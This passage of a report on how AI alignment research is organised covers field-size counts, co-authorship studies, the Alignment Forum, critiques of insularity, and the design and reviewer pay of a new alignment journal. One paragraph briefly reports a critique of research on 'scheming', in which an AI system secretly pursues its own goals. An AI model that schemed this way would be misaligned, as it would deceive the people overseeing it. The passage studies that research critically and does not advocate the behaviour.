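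A venue for such papers would also share arXiv's problem with AI-written text. In 2026, NeurIPS's position-paper track announced that it would reject 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review because it judged them to be AI-written. It asked for evidence that people had been substantially involved in writing another 123. An experimental paper at least reports results that others can check, but reviewers may need hours to discover that a fluent argument has no substance.

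An alignment venue could fill some of this gap by sending every conceptual submission to two separate groups of reviewers. With 50 papers and a true disagreement rate of 25%, the measured rate would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. That is barely precise enough to distinguish the reviewers from two committees that each accept a quarter of the papers at random. Reviewing every submission twice would also double the work for the few people able to do it.

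## How alignment research circulates: counts, documents and interviews

Whether alignment needs its own venue depends partly on how many people work on it and how they already exchange results. Nobody seems to have surveyed these researchers about their contacts the way Crane surveyed the rural sociologists. The evidence consists of counts of staff and papers, documents from the people who set up the field's forum, and a few studies based on observation or interviews.

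### How many people work on alignment

The best current estimate of the field's size comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a LessWrong post of September 2025. He listed 67 active organisations that do technical AI safety research and estimated the full-time-equivalent staff at each, for a total of 604. He estimated that another 500 people worked in policy, governance and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were about 300 technical staff and 100 in the other areas, so the technical staff had doubled in three years, growing about 26% a year.

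These figures are rough, because McAleese made what he calls an intuitive guess after looking at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work. Readers pointed out that one organisation appeared twice and that Google DeepMind's safety team probably had over 40people, not the 30 he had counted. Another reader noticed that his figures for past years had risen when he revised them, and suspected that he was still missing between a third and a half of the field, which would put the true technical total at roughly 900 to 1,200. Part of that rise came from a new assumption that each organisation had always been as big as it was in 2025, which weakens the reader's argument. But McAleese did leave out people who work on safety only some of the time, and large companies may employ many of them.

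Conference records give much higher numbers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 9,634 authors whose papers were all about safety. Only 1,233 of them had written more than one paper.

| What the count covers | Number |
|---|---|
| Members of the Alignment Forum at its launch in 2018 | 50 to 100 |
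| Full-time technical staff in 2025 (*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*) | about 600 |
| Authors with two or more conference papers, all on safety (Roytburg and Miller) | 1,233 |
| Authors with one or more conference papers, all on safety (Roytburg and Miller) | 9,634 |

Like Crane's rural sociologists, most of these authors have written only one paper, although many are newcomers who have not had time to write a second. All the counts after 2018 also cover AI safety, which includes much security and robustness research, so the number of people working on alignment in the narrow sense is smaller.

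In 2018 the founders of the Alignment Forum thought that 50 to 100 people worked in the field, which is about the size of one of Price's invisible colleges. McAleese's list for 2025 has 599 technical staff, more than both Price's ceiling of a hundred for personal contact and his "few hundred" for a narrow strip of the research front. But the list covers several distinct subjects, such as interpretability and the safety of language models, and the main contributors to any one of them may still all know each other. Alignment is now better described as a specialty containing several invisible colleges.

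### Maps of the published papers

Mainstream conferences publish far more safety research than they used to. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics by their titles and abstracts. The share about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking the share about ethics. The conferences also grew, so the number of safety papers rose from about 35 a year to about 1,290. Silva counted work on aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems as safety research, so many of these papers probably come from security researchers who have no contact with the alignment network.

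About 97% of the safety papers appeared at machine-learning and language-processing conferences, almost the same share as for all papers in the sample (97.5%), so this figure is not evidence that safety research is separate from ethics research. The two differ more in content. Silva found that 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, against 78% of ethics papers, and that only eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Part of this contrast comes from the method. The models had to put each paper in a single category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would normally count as ethics.

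Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. By their measure, 83.1% of the links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. If people had chosen co-authors regardless of field, about half of the links would have done so. Researchers in both groups therefore mostly write with others in their own field.

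However, the 83.1% figure apparently leaves out authors with a mixed record or assigns them to one side. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were to another safety researcher, and the equivalent for ethics was 68.2%. These two percentages combine to give exactly 83.1% if there are only two groups. There were 2,328 mixed authors, 51% of the network. Some may have counted as mixed only because an abstract contained a keyword from the other field, but a network in which half of the regular authors work in both fields is less divided than it appears from the 83.1% figure.

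Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields depends on a few people and would break without them. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9%. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the figure to zero in both cases. Most of the apparent fragility is therefore a feature of co-authorship networks generally, where a few prolific people connect everybody else. The evidence is better for a modest distance between the fields, since 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

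AI safety and AI ethics share more subjects than researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 from the two main ethics conferences. Ethics researchers mostly studied injustice and harms that had already happened, while safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do. Both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. An earlier review by the same pair, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), mapped the terms in peer-reviewed safety papers and found four clusters. The largest concerned trust, accountability and safety assurance. Others covered classification and safe reinforcement learning (training by trial and error while avoiding dangerous mistakes). Most of these topics would be familiar to an ordinary machine-learning researcher or safety engineer.

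How separate the fields look also depends on how "safety" is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that "AI safety" should cover all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include work on bias and privacy. On their definition, Roytburg and Miller's divide lies within a single field. They add that such boundaries affect who collaborates and whom governments consult, and that these effects grow once journals and conferences are built around the boundaries. The founders of an alignment journal would therefore be drawing a boundary around the field as well as serving the researchers in it.

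### What the maps leave out

Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, and their sample also lacks journals, company reports and the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sought broader coverage but found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety alone, so they gathered papers from 35 organisations and some individual researchers. These made up 1,397 of their 1,780 safety papers, or 78%. They left out blog posts, which seldom have the metadata such a study needs.

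According to *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), researchers had put about 2,000 posts on the Alignment Forum by its third year, more than the number of safety papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample. The posts range from finished papers to a few paragraphs of speculation, so the two counts are not directly comparable. Still, a map of the field that leaves them out misses much of its theoretical work and nearly all of its arguments about what to work on.

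Public maps can't include research that companies keep to themselves, and joint papers don't show who reads whose drafts or who talks over lunch. Most of the people missing from the maps don't submit to conferences, so the maps probably make alignment look better connected to mainstream machine learning than it is.

### Why the founders chose a forum

The team that ran LessWrong built the Alignment Forum, which replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, a smaller site dating from about 2015. A trial version opened on 10 July 2018 and the full site on 29 October, according to *AI Alignment Forum*, an entry on a website for effective altruists (people in a philanthropic movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good).

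The founders wrote that twenty years earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but they thought an online forum could now provide faster and more thorough peer review. They also wanted newcomers to be able to watch experts at work. Several organisations already had blogs, but none was a good place for 50 to 100 people at different institutions to talk to each other.

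Before the launch, they asked 34 prospective users how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from one to five. New theoretical research scored 4.4, new machine-learning research 4.2, and informal discussion of methods and background assumptions 4.1. Journals print very little of this informal discussion.

Only members can post directly on the Forum. It began with 50 to 100 members, and the founders expected to add others slowly, with help from moderators from the main research organisations. Everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anybody can open an account and comment. Members can promote good LessWrong posts and comments to the Forum, so an unknown person can get in by writing on LessWrong and being noticed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that new members must still earn "significant trust" from existing ones, and that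 a job in alignment research is not enough by itself.

Users have disagreed about how closed the Forum is. One worried about having to tell academic colleagues that the way into an AI safety forum was to post on a site about rationality. Another replied that writing a LessWrong post and messaging a moderator is easier than submitting a paper to a conference. It is certainly easier, but a conference has to give every author a decision with reasons, while Forum members don't have to respond to a stranger's post and may never read it.

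Posts that attract attention can draw lively discussion. The Forum had about 9,000 comments by 2021, or 4.5 per post, while the papers in *Nature*'s 2006 open-review trial received an average of 1.3. The comparison is loose, because many forum comments are short and many are the author's own replies, but it suggests that open comment works better among people who already know each other's work. The founders were right about speed, but nobody has counted how many posts receive comments as thorough as a referee's report.

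### Invitation workshops and conference tracks

The field's meetings have moved closer to mainstream machine learning than its forum has. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, began a series of Alignment Workshops in San Francisco in early 2023. It has since held them in New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore and San Diego, each time just before a big machine-learning conference in the same city, so a professor travelling to NeurIPS, for example, can attend by arriving a day or two early.

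Attendance is by invitation, which lets the organisers approach academics who would never think of posting on LessWrong and keeps the meeting small enough for conversation. It also means that a few people choose the guests, as at the Macy conferences, where the same camps came back each year.

AAAI added a special track on alignment for its 2026 meeting. The track gives alignment researchers much of what they would want from a new venue. Its papers go into archival proceedings that universities already recognise, and its organisers can look for reviewers who know the subject. But alignment researchers do not control the track, and a later committee could drop it.

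The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together. Roytburg and Miller welcomed it, but noticed that its call for papers still put the two subjects in separate tracks. They recommend joint tracks with reviewers from both fields. Unlike a shared venue alone, this would at least require reviewers from each field to read work from the other.

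### Studying the field's culture

The best-known study of how the field produces and spreads its ideas is by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. It appeared in 2024 in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes it as an ethnography. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, where several of the team worked, lists the four areas they examined:

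- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of progress in AI
- research papers
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups, interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and the risk of human extinction, had merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its recruitment and research reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus reading group, follows debates on the forums, and decides on a career in reducing AI risk. She takes a job at a company that builds language models, and in her spare time she reads safety papers from the same forums. As such people move into companies, universities and policy organisations, they take the community's ideas with them.

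Ahmed and colleagues convincingly describe how people enter the field, but they do not show that its conclusions are wrong or compare it with other young sciences. The phage group also recruited through its own course and had a charismatic leader. The alignment community differs more clearly in its moral purpose and wealthy donors, which might make it harder for members to conclude that the problem is less serious than they thought. Most of the material the team studied was public, so private drafts and conversations inside companies are missing here as well.

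Interviews can capture some of what counts and documents miss. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on 17 conversations with people in the field. The interviewer found more disagreement among them than expected, and many ideas that nobody had written down. The disagreement is evidence against the idea that everyone in the network thinks alike, although all 17 took the risk of extinction from AI at least somewhat seriously. The report is also explicitly one person's interpretation of a loose set of conversations. Members of the network can learn the unwritten ideas by talking to each other, while an outsider may spend months criticising an argument that its supporters have already abandoned.

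### Why some researchers don't write papers

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who works on alignment, set out the reasons he had heard in *Publish or Perish*, a LessWrong post of 2023. It is a stylised account of a few conversations with people outside both universities and the big AI companies. When he urged them to publish at machine-learning conferences, they gave three reasons:

1. They could already talk to everyone they wanted to talk to.
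2. They did not know how to write machine-learning papers.
3. They were too busy, and none of them wanted to do it.

Krueger answered the first reason by saying that these researchers were failing to reach people they didn't know who had useful expertise, and the second by saying that they could learn or hire help. He took the third as a sign of bad incentives and proposed that funders should require work that outsiders can read. He also made what he called a cynical suggestion, that staying out of journals protects researchers from competition because newcomers have to come to them and ask.

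Several readers rejected this last idea, since anyone can follow a link to a forum post. One commenter, who had worked on alignment for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper, objected more convincingly that aiming for conferences could take enough time to halve some people's research output, or could change what they chose to study. This person reached neuroscientists through blog posts and emails instead, and thought more of them knew the work as a result. Another commenter answered that publication is a public good. The author does the work and other people get most of the benefit, so researchers will publish too little even if each judges their own interests correctly.

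The public-good argument is sound and justifies paying people to write clearly for outsiders, but it doesn't show whether their work also needs peer review. Some readers recommended arXiv as a compromise, and one had turned two forum pieces into preprints after substantially rewriting and expanding them. ArXiv's 2025 rule on position papers has made that compromise less useful for conceptual work.

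Other comments concern certification. One reader had shown forum articles to people in machine learning, who said they had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason. Some could not tell whether the articles were wrong. These anecdotes come from people who chose to comment, but they suggest that forum articles carry little weight with outsiders.

### Four charges of insularity

In 2025 Transformer, a publication about AI, brought together the main criticisms in an article based on conversations with researchers in universities, companies and non-profits. It argues that the field escaped academia's slowness but lost the outside scrutiny and public trust that came with academia. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is also one of the largest funders of AI safety. If anything, this makes the article's criticism of the field's donors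 more credible.

Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside neural networks, ignore academic venues and so rediscover methods that already exist. A reader of Krueger's post made a similar complaint about forum writers who applied the mathematics of complex systems to language models as though the idea were new. Such repetition is to be expected if no referee from the older field sees the work.

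The charge that alignment researchers reinvent existing work may be becoming outdated, because hundreds of safety papers now appear at the main conferences and interpretability papers have good venues. Nobody has measured how common reinvention is. It also happens in fields with plenty of journals, as it did when physicists began studying networks. An alignment journal would help only if its editors sent papers to referees from outside alignment.

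In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They fear that scheming research could repeat the earlier field's mistakes, because a small set of overlapping authors, who already expected dangerous AI, write most of the papers. In the 1970s, several teams had reported that chimpanzees could combine signs into something like sentences. Herbert Terrace then studied video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim was largely copying signs his teachers had just made. The earlier researchers had relied too much on striking anecdotes and had read human abilities into the animals. Summerfield and colleagues take the risk of scheming seriously and want stricter experiments.

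Researchers who study scheming in AI models have one big advantage over those who studied apes. Few laboratories could raise a chimpanzee to check a result, but anyone with access to a public model can repeat an experiment on it in an afternoon. They may not do so often. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. The study cannot establish much, because one person assessed the papers and, with a sample of ten, the true share citing such checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie also had no comparison group from ordinary machine learning, where replications may be just as rare. Even so, the finding suggests that a practical test for any alignment venue is whether it publishes replications, including failed ones.

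Alignment research relies on a narrow set of funders. Coefficient Giving has spent more than $205 million on work related to transformative AI since January 2024. Donors with links to effective altruism also pay for training programmes such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. Funders, researchers and company staff often live in the same few cities and share offices, and some marry each other. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the fashion for mechanistic interpretability on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

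The usual reply is that government agencies showed little interest in alignment, and these donors came early because nobody else would. That explains why funding is concentrated, but the concentration may still be harmful. Employers do not always follow the same fashion, however. Google DeepMind, for example, cut back some of its own mechanistic interpretability research. Testing the charge properly would require comparing the projects these donors accept with those they turn down. Recruitment raises a similar difficulty. Alex Altair, who runs a small research team, told Transformer that taking on people he knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. He is surely right, but if every team does this, the field will have few of the weak ties that bring in ideas from elsewhere.

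From about 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind became stricter about what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff checking papers for unflattering implications, and said researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, but doubted this would still be true.

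This is the hardest of the four charges to answer. If companies release reassuring results more readily than alarming ones, readers get a biased sample, however good each paper is. Publishing at academic conferences would not fix this. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, quoted in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), argue that a small group of industrialists already constrains what mainstream computer science can publish. A journal could ask authors to declare who had to approve a paper, but readers still would not see the papers a company held back. The evidence for this charge comes from a few former employees of one company, some of them anonymous, so it is unclear how much research companies have withheld.

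### Speed, discussion and neglected topics

Researchers defend the field's habits mainly by citing the need for speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Hilton added that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they cannot spend time writing.

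Researchers can post work immediately and still submit it for review, so speed is a poor reason to skip review. Physicists have done both for decades, and machine-learning researchers routinely put a paper on arXiv and submit it to a conference in the same month. Skipping review mainly saves the hours that authors would spend on formatting, revision and replies to referees. Someone who is confident that AI will transform the world in two years might reasonably skip it to save that time. The argument is much weaker for people who expect to need public support or government action, because they will have to persuade readers who do not use the forums.

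The quality of discussion is a better defence. Transformer, though critical, says that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum host detailed, good-natured exchanges that are rare in traditional venues. One of Krueger's commenters described reading a neuroscience paper closely and hearing from its author that perhaps nobody else had, apart from the referees and close collaborators. But most of the people in these exchanges are already in the network. Krueger has written that some claims on LessWrong lead established academics to dismiss its users as overconfident amateurs, and the site's posts on transhumanism and eugenics make this worse. The experts who could best challenge the field's assumptions are therefore among the least likely to take part.

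Forum posts are also free to read, which is an advantage over many journals but not over machine-learning conferences, whose papers are generally free online.

The last defence is that some alignment research has no other suitable outlet. *An Alignment Journal*, written by the founders of a planned alignment journal, says researchers commonly report that conferences poorly serve foundational work such as the theory of agents, formal proofs of safety and the theory behind interpretability. Nobody has published figures on how often conferences reject such papers or how many are never submitted. The claim is still believable, because conceptual papers are hard for busy conference reviewers to judge. Krueger's advice to publish at machine-learning conferences may be impractical for this kind of work.

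## Attempts to found a peer-reviewed venue for alignment

The founders of the Alignment Forum chose a forum over a journal in 2018, but others kept proposing a journal. An early post called *Idea* suggested an open-access journal that one to three volunteers could run. It also listed reasons against one, such as that preprints were good enough and that reviewing would take time away from research. By 2021 nobody had commented on it. A longer proposal in January 2021 started a debate in which several people predicted how a journal would affect the field and one said when it would be worth starting. A journal opened to all authors in October 2026, so we can now start checking these claims.

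### The 2021 proposal

*The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* (2021), a post on the Alignment Forum, argued that conferences find some alignment research hard to accept. Its examples were *Logical Induction*, about assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, about how training might produce a system with goals of its own. The post also argued that even when a conference accepts an alignment paper, the reviewers probably won't judge it as alignment researchers would. It added that good work was scattered, so people found it by following particular researchers and could easily get stuck with the first approach they came across.

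The proposed journal would have one editor from each large alignment organisation and perhaps a few independent researchers. At least one reviewer of each paper would come from a different part of the field. Authors would have to explain how their work might help align AI, and separately discuss any information hazards, or ways that publication could help someone do harm. Reviewers would sign their reports, which would appear with the paper.

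The proposer thought that anonymity hardly works in a small field, having learned during a PhD to identify most of the reviewers who knew enough to study a paper properly. Authors in alignment can probably guess who such reviewers are too, but they can't be certain. And more people refused to review for the *BMJ* when they had to sign their reviews.

In the post, the proposer also responded to the worry that a journal would bring "publish or perish" to a field that had mostly escaped it, arguing that this would not happen as long as nobody tied jobs or funding to publishing there. But a journal that employers and funders ignore does nothing for its authors' careers, and if they do value its certification, researchers will feel some pressure to publish in it.

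### Prestige, isolation and feedback

A commenter named Ryan made the most detailed case against a new journal. Ryan thought that journals mainly certify work, and that this helps a field and its researchers only if the journal has prestige. By Ryan's account, safety papers were starting to get into NeurIPS and AAAI, where organisers had added safety keywords and the average reviewer was now neutral or even mildly sympathetic. A new journal would by default have no more prestige than *Futures* or the AGI journal. Ryan thought it might even do damage, because people on Twitter had criticised the *Journal of Causal Inference*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl had helped to establish, even though causal inference was a more advanced field than AI safety. Another commenter had heard safety researchers dismiss papers in the AGI journal as "probably not worth reading".

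David, another commenter, feared that a separate journal would further isolate safety research from mainstream AI and make academic careers harder, because narrow journals count for little on most measures of prestige. The proposer replied that computer scientists usually publish a preprint, then a conference paper, then sometimes a journal article, so the journal could take extended versions of conference papers and authors would not have to choose between the two. At least one sceptic found this reassuring. However, it would not help authors whose work conferences reject, and the journal was supposed to help them.

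Several people also doubted that peer review would produce useful feedback. A physicist said the only helpful thing referees had ever done was find a typo in an equation. David had found reviews at specialised journals less useful than informal comments on AI safety ideas. The proposer answered that forum posts rarely got deep comments, and that the best criticism was in private Google Docs, which outsiders never saw.

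Both sides may have been right about their own experience. Someone with well-informed friends gets good comments without a journal, as Sydney Brenner did without the Information Exchange Groups, while a newcomer may get none. The proposer later suggested a simpler remedy for newcomers, in which forum users would earn a token for each review they wrote and spend it on a review of their own post. The commenter who had mentioned the AGI journal was willing to try that.

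One objection was that the plan contained a paradox. Researchers worried about extinction from AI often choose a subject because it is important and academia neglects it, partly for its lack of prestige. If a journal gave the subject prestige, academics would take it up, and the original researchers and their donors would move on to something else.

This is a reasonable description of how some people choose topics, but a weak argument against a journal. If academics take over a neglected subject, the journal has succeeded on that subject. Something similar has happened to interpretability, which the organisers of *Proceedings of ILIAD* now mostly leave to other venues. The paradox does imply that such a journal can't keep a fixed list of topics. Its editors would have to keep moving to subjects that conferences still refuse, and would lose each one about when it began to bring the journal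 credit.

### Ryan's four conditions

Ryan thought the balance would probably change within one and a half to three years. When asked to be specific, Ryan gave four conditions that should mostly hold before anyone started a journal, as a rough guide rather than a firm trigger.

| Condition in 2021 | Evidence in 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers publish 3 to 10 times as many papers a year as causal inference researchers did in 2021 | About 1,290 safety papers at ten conferences in 2025, up from 35 in 2020 | Probably, if causal inference means a narrow field |
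| About three strongly aligned tenured professors at top-10 universities, and three mostly aligned ones with around 10,000 citations, want to be editors | Eight senior editors, including professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London | Partly |
| More than 20 great papers a year can't get into top AI venues (Ryan's guess for 2021 was two) | No count | Not shown |
| A better than 20% chance that someone else starts a similar but worse journal within three years | Several groups have started venues or tracks | Probably, before the journal was founded |

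Ryan didn't say how many papers causal inference researchers were publishing. There were 1,290 safety papers, so meeting the lower threshold of three times requires fewer than 430 causal inference papers. This is believable for the computer scientists who work on causal inference, but not if one adds all the statisticians, economists and epidemiologists. Most of the 1,290 are also too applied for the journal that eventually opened, so growth in the total is a poor guide to how many papers the journal could attract.

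The condition about professors is nearly met. According to the Alignment Journal's announcement of its boards, the senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an associate professor at MIT, and Benjamin Van Roy, a professor at Stanford. Vince Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon would be a third from a leading computer science department, but he is an adviser and does not normally handle papers. Ryan wanted people whose names would lend the journal status, and the board is much stronger in that respect than seemed likely in 2021.

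The case for a journal depends mostly on how many great papers have no other suitable venue. The ILIAD organisers got enough submissions for a volume of nine papers, but some of those could have gone elsewhere, and probably not all nine are great. Other venues have also improved, most obviously with the alignment track at AAAI (2026). But people seldom write up work that they expect every venue to reject, so counting rejected papers would understate demand. Nobody knows how many great papers lack a venue, though the journal's founders are in effect betting that there are more than 20 a year.

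### A trial run at two conferences

ILIAD is an organisation for mathematical research on alignment. About 120 people attended its first conference, in Berkeley in late August and early September 2024. The organisers decided to publish some of the papers, although several people had warned them that it would take an enormous amount of work. *Proceedings of ILIAD* reports that the first issue had nine workshop papers and took more than eight months. The organisers called taking that long "silly" in a field where many people expect AI to change everything soon.

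The organisers asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. None of the organisers had much experience of running a review process or could make it their main job, and they struggled to apply a consistent standard. Their biggest worry had been getting too few submissions, but they received enough and thought the general quality was good.

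For the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the organizers set a target of two months or less and changed most of the process. They planned to match reviewers to papers by expertise and interest, and to post submissions publicly so that anyone could send in a review. The papers remained non-archival.

Reviewers were to receive $200 for a useful report and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public guide to the paper. If half the reviews were excellent, the average payment would be $300 per review. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper, plus $100 for the abstract, the cost would come to about $850 a paper.

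The trial has produced little evidence so far on whether paying reviewers works. The Alignment Journal's founders, who overlap with the ILIAD team, wrote in April 2026 that they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of the payment. First reports had arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer authors after the conference. The first reports may therefore have been prompt because of the conference deadline rather than the payment.

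### Reviewer abstracts

The reviewer abstracts are the most original part of the trial. The organisers asked reviewers for 150 to 500 words on what a paper contains, how it relates to earlier work, its weaknesses and who should read it. They also asked reviewers to describe weaknesses without giving an overall verdict, so that readers could judge the paper themselves.

One ODYSSEY paper presented a mathematical model in which an AI system can use its limited capacity for either separate tasks or general skills. According to the paper's abstract, general abilities appear suddenly once the system is large enough. In the reviewer abstract, Rif A. Saurous confirms this but adds that nothing in the model learns, the paper doesn't explain why the jump happens, and nobody knows which parameter values are realistic. Readers deciding whether to worry about sudden jumps in real systems need the reviewer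 abstract at least as much as the paper's own.

The founders chose this example to show the idea at its best. Authors can also ask for changes to a reviewer abstract, and may withdraw the paper if they object to the final wording. This gives them some power to soften the abstract, because an editor who has spent months on a paper won't want to lose it. The organisers expected quarrels but found very few, which could mean that the abstracts were fair or that they were gentle. Only accepted papers get a reviewer abstract, so readers get no warning about the papers that reviewers thought worst.

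### What the Alignment Journal publishes

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, the managing editors, lead the effort to start the Alignment Journal. They chose a journal over a conference because they wanted to publish continuously, avoid organising an event and recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, whereas conferences draw most of their reviewers from their own authors. On 29 October, the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) also switched to taking papers all year, though it still invites authors to present at an annual conference. It had previously reviewed all papers at one time of year, for the conference, and its editors found that they were assigning reviewers by availability more than by expertise. The Alignment Journal has no conference of its own, though ILIAD is a sister project, and the histories of other fields suggest that meetings recruit people better than journals do.

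The journal's scope is narrow and theoretical. A paper should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem, a safety protocol with a proven guarantee, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". The editors want to connect alignment with subjects such as game theory, learning theory, statistical physics and moral philosophy. They also welcome rigorous experiments on misalignment in the most advanced AI systems. For now they are unlikely to review papers on ethics, governance, AI's effects on society or AI security, so the journal won't do much to bring safety and ethics researchers together.

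Editors judge papers by three criteria:

- **Correctness.** Proofs and arguments must be sound, and serious caveats must be prominent, for example in the abstract.
- **Insight.** The paper must improve the understanding of intelligent systems in a principled way. A better benchmark score is not enough, but a good synthesis of known results can be.
- **Value.** For at least some alignment researchers, the paper should be "the most valuable thing to read now".

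The last criterion is less strict than it sounds, because almost any competent paper is the best thing to read for somebody with narrow enough interests. Its strictness depends largely on how the editors interpret "some".

Editors reject papers that plainly fail these criteria without sending them to reviewers. The examples they list are benchmarks and datasets, evaluations of what a model can do without any theory behind them, interpretability findings that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish, surveys without much synthesis, and research agendas or position papers with little technical content. Editors would probably reject most of the safety papers now appearing at conferences at this stage. That is sensible for a small journal, because conferences already publish those papers.

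The policy on failed results is more mixed. The editors say they want more impossibility theorems, counterexamples and refutations of published work. Before the launch, though, one of the founders said they did not yet plan to accept replications of experiments, partly to keep the scope narrow. A researcher who fails to reproduce a famous result might be able to submit the failure as a refutation, but a successful replication has no obvious place in the journal, even though the field rarely checks its experiments and needs both.

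### Editors and money

An action editor recruits each paper's reviewers and leads the discussion, supervised by a senior editor. Until they adopt formal rules, the eight senior editors decide appeals and policy by consensus. They include academics such as the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe, and people who became known largely within the alignment community, such as Vanessa Kosoy. The seven advisers include Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard way of training chatbots from human feedback, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. Advisers don't choose papers, but one of them may hear complaints against the editors.

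The journal is a project of Principles of Intelligence, a non-profit that also runs ILIAD, and the founders expect to make it independent later. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is providing smaller support, and NTT Research is providing in-kind support. Most of these funders are from within AI safety, so the journal does not reduce the field's dependence on a narrow group of donors. The founders have said they would like a broad base of funders, as arXiv has, and that money from AI companies would create too great a risk of bias.

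Some risk remains even without the companies' money. Van Roy leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Tsimerman works at OpenAI. A strong board would be hard to find without such people, but the editors need clear rules about who may handle a paper from a colleague's company. In April the founders listed conflicts of interest among the policies they had not yet settled.

### From preprint to publication

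Authors must post a preprint under their own names on a server such as arXiv before they submit, so readers can see the work immediately, whatever the outcome of review. The editors make exceptions for papers that the relevant server does not allow, such as unreviewed surveys and position papers in computer science, which arXiv rejects. An author could submit a survey to the journal first and, if it is accepted, post it to arXiv with proof of acceptance, provided that arXiv's moderators recognise such a new journal.

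The journal is archival, unlike the ILIAD proceedings, and the founders knew that this would deter some authors. Authors may submit a conference paper only if they have extended it substantially, and adding proofs omitted for lack of space does not count. For the first few years, most authors with a strong paper will choose a well-known conference over a journal that employers have not heard of.

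Papers that pass the editors' initial check appear on the website while they are under review, and any researcher can volunteer to review one, though the editor decides whether the volunteer is qualified. *SciPost Physics*, which the Alignment Journal's founders cite as a precedent, also invites reports on a public list of submissions. Volunteers are likely to be interested in the paper, which is a major advantage, but they may also be its author's friends or rivals. Public listing also lets people work out which papers the journal rejected, since those papers appear on the list but the journal never publishes them.

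The April plan was to keep reviewers anonymous during the discussion and to publish their names by default if the paper was accepted. The founders admit that a reviewer who gets a good paper rejected would stay anonymous.

Authors and reviewers may use language models without limit but remain responsible for what they submit. The founders are also considering buying a specialised AI report on each paper, which one service sells for $30 to $50. Reviewers would probably see it only after writing their own reports, so that they don't all start from the same list of faults. The founders have no plans to ban AI-written papers and did not expect many bad ones at the start. If many do arrive, the editors, who are unpaid under the April plan, will be the first to handle them.

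### What a review would pay

In April the founders proposed a starting pay scale for reviewers, which they expected to change. A reviewer would get $100 plus $20 per page, excluding appendices. An excellent review would double this. Finishing early would add $100 for each full week before the four-week deadline, and writing the reviewer abstract would add $300. For a 20-page paper, their two examples work out as follows.

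| | Standard review, within three weeks | Excellent review, within two weeks, with the reviewer abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Basic payment ($100 + 20 × $20) | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for an excellent review | $0 | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | $0 | $300 |
| **Total** | **$600** | **$1,500** |
| Equivalent at ODYSSEY | $200 | $500 |

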